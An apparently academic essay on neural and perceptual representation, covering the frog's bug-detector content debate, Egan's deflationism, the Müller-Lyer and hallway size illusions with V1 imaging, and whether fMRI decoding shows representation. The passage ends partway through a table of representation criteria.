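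This offers a way to avoid the disjunction problem. If the function of the woman's "cat" pattern is to guide her behaviour towards cats alone, the pattern is in error when a small fox triggers it. Evolution is unlikely to have given her a mechanism specifically for cats, so the function would have to come from learning, which some of these theories count as another kind of selection.

The standard test case is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active, and then for the feature of that stimulus that mattered, meaning that changing everything else made little difference. They found four types of fibre. Each fibre is sensitive to one patch of the scene, called its receptive field. The most famous type responds best when a dark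 object smaller than this field enters it, stops, and then moves about intermittently.

Changes in lighting do not affect the fibres' response, and a picture of grass and flowers moving in the background does not cause one. In a passage reprinted in *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, the scientists admit they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* also quotes their observation that a frog surrounded by food will starve if the food does not move.

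Most small dark moving things around a pond are flies, which frogs eat. The signal that makes a frog snap might therefore mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Suppose an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The signal was wrong if it meant "fly" or "food", but right if it meant "small dark moving thing".

The frog's evolutionary history does not obviously settle what its signal represents. Its ancestors survived because what they caught was nutritious, but they caught it with a mechanism that responds to small dark moving things. Theories differ depending on which of these facts they emphasise. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, contrasts two accounts of a toad's signal. Karen Neander holds that it represents a moving wormlike stimulus, while Shea holds that it represents a nutritious flying object. *Beyond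 Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem without reaching agreement.

This only partly helps Carvalho and Figueiredo. If a frog alone in a pond snaps at a drifting seed, it gets no meal, so the snap has failed whether or not anyone is watching. But it is still unclear whether the signal was false or correctly represented a small, dark, moving thing that happened to be inedible. The function theorist can therefore judge the frog's behaviour by a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, but still has to show which standard applies to the signal.

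Another problem is that such theories seem to find representations almost everywhere. Morgan and Piccinini discuss bacteria whose magnetosomes, tiny structures containing magnetic crystals, help them reach oxygen-free water. Philosophers have argued about whether a magnetosome represents north or oxygen-free water. William Ramsey objects that it is unclear why a magnetosome should represent anything, since it simply causes the bacterium to move in a certain direction. He makes the same objection about many supposed representations in the brain, which he compares to the sensor in an automatic tap.

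On Ramsey's view, a real representation stands in for its object, as a subway map stands in for the subway when a traveller uses its layout to plan a route. Morgan and Piccinini reply that the brain contains many such models, including networks that track eye position and an animal's location. But they accept that representations in this sense also occur in plants. So even if the woman's visual cortex represents a cat without an observer's help, that isn't enough to show that her seeing the cat is a representation.

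### Content as the theorist's gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan draws a different lesson from the frog. Egan argues that an internal state can be a real part of how a brain works while its content is only a "gloss", an informal description that a theorist adds for some purpose. A theorist interested in the frog's place in its ecosystem may say that the signal means "fly". Another explaining how the signal helps the frog survive may say "food", and a third studying the mechanism may say "small dark moving thing". None of these descriptions is wrong, because no special relation between the signal and the world makes just one of them correct.

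Egan's reasoning is clearest in the case of edge detection. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of the visual system takes in the brightness I at each point of an image. It blurs the image slightly with a bell-shaped filter G and then measures how sharply the brightness changes, a calculation written ∇²G ∗ I. In ordinary surroundings, sudden changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan argues that the calculation and this fact about the surroundings together explain how the creature finds edges. In her view, saying that the output represents an edge adds nothing to the explanation but is useful because it lets the theorist call the output mistaken when a shadow causes it.

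Egan agrees with Carvalho and Figueiredo that the content of neural activity depends on the person describing it, but unlike them, she extends this view to private states. As Orlandi explains, Egan thinks that saying someone believes it is raining uses a sentence to pick out the state behind her rain-related behaviour, much as "20°C" uses a number to pick out a temperature. On this view, seeing something red is having the kind of experience people typically have when something red is in front of them. Egan's position is more consistent than Carvalho and Figueiredo's, but it brings back the difficulty about interpreters, because a theorist's purposes and descriptions are also about things.

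Orlandi also finds the argument from the frog unpersuasive. A toad's signal may represent something, and its content may not depend entirely on our interests, even if we cannot say exactly what that content is. Some descriptions, such as "thunderstorm", are clearly wrong whatever we are trying to explain. Egan can reply that she accepts the facts about what the signal correlates with, and that these rule out "thunderstorm". She denies that they single out one of the remaining descriptions. Orlandi's objection therefore works against the view that content is whatever a theorist says it is, but Egan's view is more limited.

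Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attack Egan's distinction between real vehicles and optional content. Neuroscientists have to work out which signals are vehicles. They look for a signal that correlates with the onset of a cue, for example, suppose that it represents the cue, and then revise both the signal and the supposed content as results come in. They may begin with the firing rate of single cells and end with the timing of spikes across a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory itself, but they concede that a finished theory might describe the same tissue in purely causal terms. If so, they have shown that neuroscientists need content to build the theory, which Egan can accept, but not that the finished theory needs it.

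Heemskerk looks for a case in which even the finished theory would need it, and finds one in a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. The response of a face cell depends on a weighted sum:

a<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>50</sub>f<sub>50</sub>

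The f's describe the face and the a's are the cell's weights. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Chang and Tsao could use the responses of about 200 such cells to reconstruct with high accuracy the face the monkey was looking at.

Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell perform the same mathematical operation and differ only in content, since one represents shape and the other appearance. Egan could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that the weights are arbitrary numbers until someone says which features of a face they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes correlations with the surroundings, so she can mention these features without calling them content.

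Heemskerk's more useful proposal for choosing between contents is that a signal represents only what later stages of the animal's own brain can extract from it. A toad's brain may be able to extract the presence of small black dots but not of flies. This rule does not depend on the theorist's purposes, and experiments can test it. It is less certain that the rule gives the right answer in this case, since someone who thinks content depends on what the signal is for will still say that it represents food.

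Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, doubts that neuroscientists need to settle whether brain activity represents anything, or for whom. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably try to understand it by treating its electrical states as 1s and 0s, because she could then use logic to model how its parts affect one another. The model can be right or wrong about the circuits whatever the states "really" represent. This explains well why neuroscientists find the word "representation" useful, and it supports Carvalho and Figueiredo's remark that representation is a helpful tool for building theories. But the word's usefulness to theorists doesn't rule out that brain activity really does represent things.

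### Observed, inferred or missing

Thomson and Piccinini think that the debate has gone on too long. In the nineteenth century, they say, neural representations were something that scientists assumed in order to explain behaviour, but experimenters now observe and manipulate them just as they do neurons. One of their main examples is area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex in which almost every neuron prefers motion in a particular direction. The evidence is of several kinds:

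- activity in MT is closely related to how well monkeys judge the direction of motion
- when experimenters stimulate a spot whose neurons prefer one direction, the monkeys tend to respond as if they saw motion in that direction
- when experimenters inactivate MT with a chemical, the monkeys become much worse at judging motion but remain as good at other visual tasks

The stimulation experiment is a problem for the view that neural activity represents something only for a researcher. The activity changes the monkey's answer whether or not anyone interprets it. If it makes the monkey report downward motion when the pattern on the screen is moving up, the monkey answers wrongly. The experimenter produced the activity and the wrong answer followed, so the link between them is more than a correlation.

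Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, accepts the experiments but denies that anyone has observed a representation in them. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and researchers infer neural activity from these changes using statistics and assumptions about how the brain divides up its tasks. An electrode records the firing of a neuron, but the firing counts as representing only if it meets criteria that come from a theory of representation.

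Drayson gives a similar answer to the argument from manipulation. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that we can believe electrons are real, whatever we think of theories about them, because experimenters can spray them at things. Stimulating MT may similarly show that certain patterns of firing are real and affect behaviour. Someone who doubts neural representations can accept this and still deny that the firing has content. Drayson argues that the case for neural representations rests on how well theories that include them explain the data, though she does not conclude that there are none. This seems right. The experiments rule out an accidental correlation, but the step from "guides behaviour" to "represents" comes from the definition of representation.

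*Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin, 2024) goes further and argues that nobody has found any neural representations under one popular definition. On that definition, something in the brain must share the structure of what it represents, as a map does, and that resemblance must itself guide action. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could match the parts of an object. Maps in the cortex do have such parts. In the somatosensory cortex, which deals with touch, neighbouring areas mostly correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. But this resemblance does not seem to guide action, because the animal would presumably behave as before if one could move the neurons around while keeping all their connections.

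An experiment with rats supports this. In 2016, Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors pointing in all directions and wired them to the somatosensory cortex. In some rats but not others, the wiring followed the cortex's map of the body, so a forward-facing sensor was connected to the area for the head. Facchin reports that all the rats learned to tell with a high rate of success where the infrared light was coming from, but those whose wiring followed the map learned faster.

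Thomson and Piccinini cite the same experiment as evidence for representations, because rats that had learned to use the sensors became disoriented when the experimenters rearranged the wiring. The two findings are compatible because a rat can learn to use almost any arrangement as long as each sensor stays connected to the same neurons, but a sudden change makes what it has learned useless. The rat therefore depends on a stable relation between its neurons and directions in space, and Thomson and Piccinini's definition requires only that. The tidy layout helps the rat learn faster, but after that it matters mainly to the researchers, who can read the map at a glance.

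## Two equal lines that look unequal: can an experience be mistaken?

In 1889 the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a drawing of two horizontal lines of the same length. Short fins at the ends of one line spread outwards, while those at the ends of the other fold back over it like arrowheads. The line with outward fins looks longer to most people, even after they measure both. Readers can try the illusion on the Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* page. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* says that people who have met the illusion before believe the lines are equal, although they still look unequal. That belief is correct, so if these people are making a mistake, it is not in what they believe.

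Carvalho and Figueiredo hold that private states have no standard of correctness. Two equal lines that look unequal seem to be a counterexample, because how the lines look to someone is a private state, but anyone can check their lengths with a ruler.

### From the illusion to content

Many philosophers take illusions to show that experiences have content. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

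1. A person's experience presents the two lines as unequal. That is how they look to her.
2. Things are as her experience presents them only if the lines are unequal.
3. The lines are equal.
4. Her experience is therefore inaccurate about their length, though it may be accurate about their colour and position on the page.
5. A state that is accurate under some conditions and inaccurate under others has content, namely that those conditions hold.

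Michael Tye, whom Phillips (2016) quotes in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, thinks this is the simplest explanation of what happens in an illusion.

Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, defends a similar argument but thinks step 5 needs more support. Every accurate experience meets the condition of being accurate, just as every blue thing meets the condition of being blue, but this condition is not what the experience is about. Siegel therefore requires that an experience convey its content to the person who has it, and starts from what that person is aware of. When someone sees a cube, it seems to them to have a certain shape, colour and location. Their experience is accurate if something there has those properties.

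Siegel also contrasts experiences with hopes. If someone hopes that winter will end soon, what she hopes may turn out true or false, but her hope is not itself accurate or inaccurate. The lines in the drawing look unequal to the viewer, who isn't hoping or supposing that they are. This is why Siegel thinks the experience itself can be wrong.

### Two standards

Suppose she says, "The top line looks longer to me." There are two things she could get right or wrong:

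- She describes her experience correctly if the top line does look longer to her. Nobody else can compare her words with how it looks, so Wittgenstein's argument about the private diary applies here if it applies anywhere.
- Her experience is correct about the lines if the top line is longer. A ruler settles that.

When she looks at the drawing, she correctly describes how the lines look to her, but her experience is wrong if the argument from illusion works. Her experience could also be right while her description is wrong, for example if the top line really were longer and looked longer, but she muddled her words and said "bottom".

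Carvalho and Figueiredo argue that nobody can verify what people say about their inner states. This argument concerns her description of her experience. Even if it is right, the experience itself still has a standard of correctness, which is the length of the lines.

Their best reply is that a ruler measures lines, not experiences. It can show that the public statement "The top line is longer" is false, much as the manometer could show that the diarist's report of her blood pressure was false. Whether anything private is also false depends on step 1, which several philosophers who don't object to talk of private experience also reject.

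### Accounts on which the experience is wrong

Representationalists such as Tye and Fred Dretske accept all five steps. They hold that what it is like to see the lines consists in how the experience represents them. Dretske explains this content by the functions of the visual system, and Tye by what a visual state tracks in good conditions. On either account, the person is in a state that ordinarily goes with unequal lines, and the fins have produced it even though the lines are equal. An outsider could in principle identify the content without asking her, by finding the relevant state of her visual system and working out what it is for or what it normally tracks. The dispute over the frog's signal suggests that working this out would be hard.

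Brewer (2007), in *Perception and its objects*, asks whether the experience represents one line as longer than it is, the other as shorter, or both, and by how much. Brewer also argues that each of the four endpoints looks to be exactly where it is. If the experience represents the endpoints in the right places but the lines as unequal, its content is impossible, since no drawing could have both features.

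Ho and Schwarzkopf's experiment in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position …* (2022) bears on both objections. They replaced each line with two dots and drew the fins as dots too. Ten people then matched the positions of the dots. On average they placed them 4.18 degrees of visual angle from the centre when the fins pointed outwards, 3.99 degrees when there were no fins, and 3.77 degrees when the fins pointed inwards. So the distance looked about 5 per cent too long with outward fins and nearly 6 per cent too short with inward fins. The endpoints looked displaced, so nothing about the content of the experience was impossible.

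This does not answer Brewer's first question, because the answer varies with the method. Ho and Schwarzkopf mention an earlier study in which people showed a weaker illusion when they adjusted endpoints than when they judged the length of lines. A representationalist may have to say that the content is imprecise, something like "one is a bit longer". Brewer thinks this is a problem, since representationalists often distinguish perception from thought by how precise their contents are.

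Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici also believe that the experience has content, but explain it differently. According to their theory, called phenomenal intentionality, a state's conscious character gives it its content. The experience is of unequal lines because of what it is like to have it, rather than what it tracks. If a brain kept alive in a vat had the same experience, it would represent unequal lines even if it had never had any contact with a line. Kriegel holds that all other content derives from the content of conscious experience.

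An outsider would then have to find out how the lines look to the person before knowing what her experience represents. Even if the outsider knew everything that her brain activity correlates with, they would still need an assumption about which brain activity goes with which conscious character.

Phenomenal intentionality explains well why the experience is of unequal lines, but less clearly why it is wrong about *these* lines. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, David Papineau discusses Mendelovici's comparison of sensory experience to a film playing in the head, and adds that the things in the film have no essential connection with the world outside. A film that shows a long line and a short one is not wrong about two lines on a page unless something makes it a film of them. A supporter of the theory could say that the page causes the experience, which connects the two. In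 that case, the experience's conscious character determines what it presents, but a public fact determines which lines it has to match.

### Accounts on which only a judgement can be wrong

Charles Travis denies that experience presents the lines as being any particular way. As Wilson (2018) explains in *Are the Senses Silent?*, Travis holds that seeing makes things available to a person, who may then judge rightly or wrongly what they are like. Travis argues that if an experience had content, the person having it should be able to recognise that content from how things look. But a thing that looks like a lemon looks just as much like a wax lemon or a lemon-shaped bar of soap. If she takes it for soap because she is in a chemist's shop, she is judging from what she knows about such shops.

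The Müller-Lyer drawing fits this argument rather well. It looks like a pair of unequal lines, but it also looks exactly like what it is, a pair of equal lines with fins. A representationalist can answer that an experience may have a content that the person having it can't tell from how things look. Wilson regards this as a possible reply, but Siegel can't use it because she requires the experience to convey its content.

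Brewer explains why people are still tempted to judge the lines unequal. In his view, what the person sees is simply the drawing. Seen from the front, it resembles a longer line further away beside a shorter line nearby, so someone could understandably take the lines to be unequal, whether or not she does. Similarly, white chalk looks red in red light because the light coming from it is like the light from red chalk.

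Brewer probably chose the wrong resemblance. Phillips points out that the illusion also occurs with solid objects that people can inspect freely, and that it gets stronger with fins at extreme angles, which people hardly ever see in the corners of real rooms. Phillips therefore considers the possibility that people who try to compare the lines respond partly to the length of the whole figure, including its fins, because vision tends to favour whole figures over their parts. The figure with outward fins really is longer. On this account, the person sees a real difference between the figures and mistakes it for a difference between the lines.

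That is a better explanation, but it is hard to apply to someone who has just measured the lines. She knows they are equal, so she makes no false judgement. If the difference still seems to her to be in the lines, a representationalist will say that this is what it means for her experience to present them as unequal. Travis and Brewer can answer that she is only inclined to judge them unequal, and resists the inclination. That judgement would be false, so they accept that some state of hers is directed at a false proposition, but they deny that this state is her seeing.

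An outsider should therefore find out what she is looking at, from where and in what light, and then which judgements she makes or is inclined to make. Looking for the content of her visual experience is a mistake.

Travis can accept that parts of the brain represent things, but Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, deny even that. They hold that basic perception is a creature's practised way of responding to its surroundings, and that content arises only with language and the shared practices that go with it. Suppose a monkey chooses between two equal sticks of food and reaches for the one with outward fins. It gains nothing by its choice, but on their view no state of the monkey was false. An outsider could discover which features the monkey responds to, but there would be no further content to identify.

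The enactivist account seems more natural for the monkey than for the woman who has measured the lines. She has language, but the lines looked unequal before she said or judged anything about them, and they presumably look unequal to young children too. Hutto and Myin have to say that the unequal look is a disposition to respond in certain ways, and that it becomes an error only when she claims that the lines are unequal.

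### Equal spheres in a hallway

None of these philosophers thinks that measuring the lines can settle the question, but scanning the brain might seem more promising. The primary visual cortex (V1) contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring patches of cortex. A larger image on the retina therefore activates a larger area of V1. Researchers had assumed that the retinal image alone determined the size of this area.

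In *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006) studied a size illusion by showing five people a computer-generated picture of a hallway with one sphere at the front and another at the back. Both spheres took up 6.5 degrees of the visual field, but the perspective made the back one look larger. When the subjects adjusted the front sphere until they thought the two images would overlap exactly, they misjudged their relative size by at least 17 per cent on average.

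In the scanner, the subjects kept their eyes on a point at the centre of each sphere while a checkerboard pattern on it flickered for ten seconds. Murray and colleagues measured the response in five patches of V1, corresponding to points along the sphere's radius and just beyond its edge. Activity extended on average 20 per cent further across the map for the back sphere than for the front one, although their images were the same size.

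They then removed the hallway and showed flat discs that really differed in size. When one disc was a quarter wider than the other, the activity again differed by about 20 per cent, so the illusion had changed activity in V1 in much the same way as a real difference in size. A control with similar brightness contrasts but no illusion produced no difference. When two converging lines and a faint gradient of brightness were the only signs of depth, the illusion was weaker and the difference in V1 fell to 9 per cent.

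Murray and colleagues could not tell from brain scans alone whether V1 neurons were firing differently or only receiving different input. For *Object-centered shifts of receptive field positions in monkey primary visual cortex*, Ni, Murray and Horwitz (2014) therefore recorded from single neurons while monkeys looked at rings in a similar hallway. *Size Constancy Mechanisms* reports that the neurons' receptive fields moved towards the centre of the ring when it was at the back of the hallway and outwards when it was at the front. When the ring was at the back, a neuron that normally responds to a point just outside it could therefore respond to the ring itself, which would explain why the activity spreads.

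Results with other illusions are mixed:

| Illusion | What people see | Activity in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, drawn with dots | dots with outward fins look further apart | shifts in the same direction |
| Helmholtz squares | a square with vertical stripes looks wider than one with horizontal stripes | follows the physical size |
| "Curveball" | patches moving straight up or down seem to veer outwards | follows the real path |

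Ho and Schwarzkopf ran both the Müller-Lyer and the curveball experiments. In the Müller-Lyer experiment, activity peaked at a point on the map corresponding to 4.49 degrees from the centre with outward fins and 3.98 degrees with inward ones. But when they excluded every part of V1 that might have been responding to the fins, they had enough data for only six people, and the smaller difference that remained was no longer statistically significant. In the curveball experiment, all ten participants saw the patches veer off, but V1 activity showed no sign of it. *An Orientation Dependent Size Illusion Is Underpinned by Processing in the Extrastriate Visual Area, LO1* (Mikellidou, Gouws and colleagues, 2016) reports the result for the squares and connects that illusion with a later visual area. V1 activity therefore reflects how things look in some illusions but not in others.

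### The experience or the report?

The subjects in the hallway experiment were not adjusting anything while the spheres flickered, so the extra activity in V1 did not come from making an adjustment. But, as with binocular rivalry, we can link the activity to the experience only if we trust what people reported.

In a simpler task that Phillips describes to show what could go wrong, people see a line of either 5 or 7 centimetres and call it "short" or "long". They say "long" more often when the line has outward fins and "short" more often when it has inward fins, but they remain equally good at telling the two lengths apart. Perhaps the fins change how long the lines look. Or perhaps the lines look just as they did without fins, and the fins change how long a line has to look before people call it long. Both models fit the answers equally well, which makes this a case of non-identifiability.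 Psychologists who have discussed the problem reject the second model because they consider the illusion undoubtedly perceptual. They are surely right, but this is obvious from how the lines look to anyone who sees the drawing, not from the answers in the task.

Measurements of V1 can help because, if the hallway affected only people's choice of words, we wouldn't expect it to change activity there while they were just looking. However, signals from later areas might carry the effects of a judgement back to V1. Murray and colleagues averaged their measurements over the period from six to ten seconds after the sphere appeared, so their results can't show the order of events.

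In *Behavioral examination of the role of the primary visual cortex in the perceived size representation*, Yoo and Joo (2023) tried to limit such feedback by showing another image straight after the spheres, a technique called backward masking. The illusion was just as strong, as long as people had seen the hallway beforehand. This makes it less likely that the illusion depends on a late judgement sent back to V1, although Yoo and Joo also had to measure the illusion through people's responses.

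Fang, Boyaci and colleagues (2008), in *Attention-dependent representation of a size illusion in human V1*, found that the effect in V1 depends on attention. It would be useful to know whether the back sphere still looks larger to someone who is attending to something else, but asking her would draw her attention to the sphere.

### Would any of these theories predict a different result?

Representationalists and supporters of phenomenal intentionality expect a difference in experience to go with some difference in the brain, but not necessarily in V1. If V1 activity had varied only with the retinal image in the hallway, both groups could have looked for the difference in a later area, as Mikellidou and colleagues did with the squares. Travis can accept that V1 represents the sphere as larger, because a representation in part of the brain is not the content of a person's experience. Hutto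 and Myin can say that V1 activity varies with both the image and the apparent depth, but that this variation is not content.

Pautz's *Naïve Realism v Representationalism* comes closest to finding a different prediction. Naïve realists, including Brewer, hold that the things a person sees are part of what her experience consists in. Pautz argues that this view gives the brain too small a role, because the similarities between experiences often match neural activity better than they match physical properties. For example, one form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway, and a tenfold increase in a sound's amplitude only doubles its loudness. Pautz imagines two people whose senses detect the same property of a tomato but whose brains process it differently. If the tomato looks different to them, that property cannot explain the difference.

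The hallway experiment is not a test of this kind, because the same people saw both spheres, and a naïve realist can explain why the spheres looked different by pointing to their different surroundings. The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which the circles around a central circle make it look larger or smaller, comes closer. Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013), in *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, showed everyone the same figures and found that the strength of the illusion varied from person to person and was correlated with the area of their V1.

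A naïve realist can still say that different brains pick up different features of the same figure. Craig French and Ian Phillips have also modified the theory so that the perceiver's own brain processes contribute to the experience, and Pautz accepts that this version would accommodate the evidence. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that findings like Pautz's add no new weight against naïve realism, because someone who already believes that colours are objective and irreducible properties of things can readily explain them. The strength of this reply depends on whether there are independent reasons to believe in such properties, and brain scans cannot provide those reasons.

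## Striped patterns decoded from the visual cortex, seen and unseen

In the hallway experiment, activity in V1 spread further when a sphere looked larger. In other experiments, researchers use the detailed pattern of activity to work out which of several things a person is looking at. Two groups published such experiments on striped images in 2005, and in one of the experiments the participants could not tell which way some of the stripes ran.

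### Training a decoder on stripes

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, scanned four people while they looked at black and white stripes tilted at one of eight angles, 22.5 degrees apart. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 3 millimetres across. In monkeys, neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in columns no more than half a millimetre wide. A human voxel probably contains many columns with different preferences, so its response hardly changes with the angle of the stripes. Kamitani and Tong still expected each voxel to respond slightly more to some angles than to others, and hoped that combining the responses of hundreds of voxels would reveal the angle.

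Their method had three steps:

1. **Recording.** Each person saw each angle at least 20 times, for 16 seconds at a time. The stripes flashed on and off and changed position at random, so that the brightness of any one point on the screen carried no information about the angle. Averaging each voxel's response over the 16 seconds turned every trial into a list of 400 numbers, one for each voxel selected in V1 and the neighbouring area V2.
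2. **Training.** The decoder had eight "detectors", one for each angle. Each detector computed a weighted sum, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>400</sub>x<sub>400</sub> + w<sub>0</sub>, in which the x's are the voxel responses and the w's are weights. A learning algorithm received trials labelled with the correct angle and adjusted the weights until each detector gave a larger sum for its own angle than for the others.
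3. **Testing.** Kamitani and Tong left out one run of scanning, trained the decoder on the rest, and applied it to the run they had left out. The detector with the largest sum gave the prediction. They repeated this until every run had served as the test.

The last step is essential because, with 400 weights per detector and fewer than 200 trials per person, the algorithm could have fitted the training trials perfectly even if the recordings had been pure noise.

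The decoder's typical error was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four participants, compared with 52.8 degrees for guessing. Most mistakes were between neighbouring angles. In two participants, a decoder trained on one day worked almost as well on scans from a month or more later.

In another experiment, participants looked at two overlapping sets of stripes at right angles to each other and attended to one of them. A decoder trained on single sets of stripes identified the attended set nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The image was the same whichever set a person attended to, so the decoder had detected something about the person as well as the image. Kamitani and Tong call this "mind-reading". But they could score the decoder only because a coloured spot had shown participants which stripes to attend to, and participants noticed small changes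 in those stripes often enough to suggest that they had done so.

### Stripes that the participants could not report

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. When four people could see the stripes clearly, a decoder using V1 identified the orientation correctly about 80 per cent of the time from a single brain image.

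Haynes and Rees then hid the stripes by masking. The stripes appeared for 17 milliseconds, followed for 167 milliseconds by a pattern containing lines in both orientations. This cycle repeated for 15 seconds with the same stripes, and then participants pressed a button to report which orientation they thought the stripes had. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The decoder was right about 57 per cent of the time, a modest result but above chance for every participant. Haynes and Rees could not reliably decode the hidden stripes from V2 and V3, the next areas along.

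So V1 contained information about the stripes that the participants could not use to answer a simple question about them. Haynes and Rees conclude that orientation-selective activity in V1 is not sufficient for conscious seeing. They assume that anyone who had experienced the orientation would have guessed better than chance. This is reasonable, because the stripes appeared about 75 times before each answer and a single glimpse would have been enough. But the result doesn't quite rule out experiences so brief that the participants forgot them before pressing the button.

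The brain may still have used the information. Haynes and Rees mention earlier experiments in which stripes too fine for people to see still produced aftereffects that depended on the stripes' orientation. Some part of the visual system presumably responded to them.

A 2007 study gives a better example of information that the brain seems not to use for the task at hand. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were telling shapes apart, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe in *Decoding the Brain*. They could decode the category of the shape from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects. Decoding from the later area succeeded only when people answered correctly. Early visual cortex showed no such difference, which suggests that the answers depended on the information in the later area.

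### From decoding to representing

Ritchie and colleagues argue against a principle they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the stimulus.
2. If the brain uses the activity as a code, there must be some way to decode it.
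3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear decoder, which only computes weighted sums, works roughly as a neuron does when it combines its inputs. Whatever a linear decoder can extract, the brain could therefore extract too.
5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence of representation.

Neuroscientists already reject the inference that brain activity represents a feature because a decoder can extract it, when the decoder is a more flexible, nonlinear one. Kamitani and Tong point out that such a decoder could work out the angle of the stripes from the brightness of the points in the picture, and nobody would say those points represent the angle.

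Ritchie and colleagues think step 4 also fails for linear decoders, because these are "greedy" and exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In V1, for example, neurons undoubtedly respond selectively to orientation, yet researchers disagree about what decoders pick up there. It may be the uneven sampling of columns, as Kamitani and Tong believed, a large-scale preference across V1 for lines that point towards the centre of gaze, or activity caused by the edges of the striped area. When Kamitani and Tong removed any such large-scale preference from their data, the average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, but Ritchie and colleagues cite later studies that support this explanation. Kamitani and Tong also accept that an uneven distribution of blood vessels could bias the voxels. A decoder could use that bias, but neurons could not, because they do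 not receive the scanner's measurements of blood oxygen.

In a more striking example, a study decoded motion correctly 86 per cent of the time using V1 and 65 per cent using the motion area MT, although fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion. Ritchie and colleagues therefore also reject the suggestion that the dictum holds for whichever region gives the best results. Failure to decode something from a region does not show that the region doesn't represent it, either. In monkeys, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI scans of certain areas, although recordings from single neurons there showed that the information was present.

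Ritchie and colleagues list papers that state or imply the dictum, in answer to scientists' occasional claim that nobody believes it. It is still in use. *Canonical template tracking*, for example, describes decoding above chance as informing us about the content of brain representations. Researchers now use the same method on language models, where they call the decoder a probe.

I think Ritchie and colleagues are right that successful decoding is not strong evidence that a brain region represents a feature, but it may still be weak evidence. Its strength depends on how often decoding would succeed if the region did not represent the feature. If a decoder succeeds for 90 per cent of the features a region represents and 60 per cent of those it does not, a success multiplies the odds that the region represents the feature by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60 per cent. These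 figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the more a decoder exploits whatever information it can find, the more often it will succeed for features the region does not represent, and the weaker the evidence will be.

### Does it help if the signal affects behaviour?

A natural remedy is to require that the activity also affect what the person does. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that a link with behaviour is enough, because V1 activity can influence later areas that guide behaviour without itself representing what researchers decode from it. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that a test combining decoding with an effect on behaviour can produce both false positives and false negatives.

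Suppose people judge how heavy objects are by looking at them, and researchers can decode mass from visual cortex, most accurately on trials where people judge correctly. Visual cortex may still represent only texture. Rocky things tend to be heavier than papery ones, so the decoder could rely on texture, and participants could infer mass from texture by reasoning. Conversely, the visual system may represent the size of an image on the retina before it corrects for distance. If only later visual processing can access that representation, no behavioural test will reveal it directly.

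Brooke-Wilson prefers a theory from C. R. Gallistel and Adam King on which brain states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, and when causes in the world produce the right states. The mathematical term for such a mirroring is a homomorphism, a mapping f for which

f(x) ∗ f(y) = f(x ∗ y)

On the right, two things combine in the world and the mapping gives the brain state for the result. On the left, the mapping gives a brain state for each thing and the brain combines those states. Both routes must lead to the same state. For example, a heavy object that falls on a pillow leaves a deep dent. If the brain represents mass, combining its states for the heavy object and the pillow should produce an expectation of a deep dent. Researchers should therefore try to decode the expected dent as well as the mass.

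This test is more demanding because texture alone is less likely to account for a whole set of related predictions, but it does not always single out one content. On Earth, an object with more mass also weighs more, so a brain state for weight would be involved in the same predictions about pillows as a brain state for mass. A physicist could separate the two on the Moon, where objects weigh less but keep the same mass, but the participants have only experienced objects on Earth.

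### Ripe apples and red apples

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort neuroscientists' evidence under four criteria. In their formulas, s is the feature that a brain response may represent, r is the response, and n is any other feature. The entropy H measures uncertainty, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces uncertainty about s. A vertical bar means "given".

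| Criterion | What researchers ask | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How well can one infer the feature from the response? | I(s;r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | How much of the variation in the response does the feature explain? | I(s;r) / H(r) |
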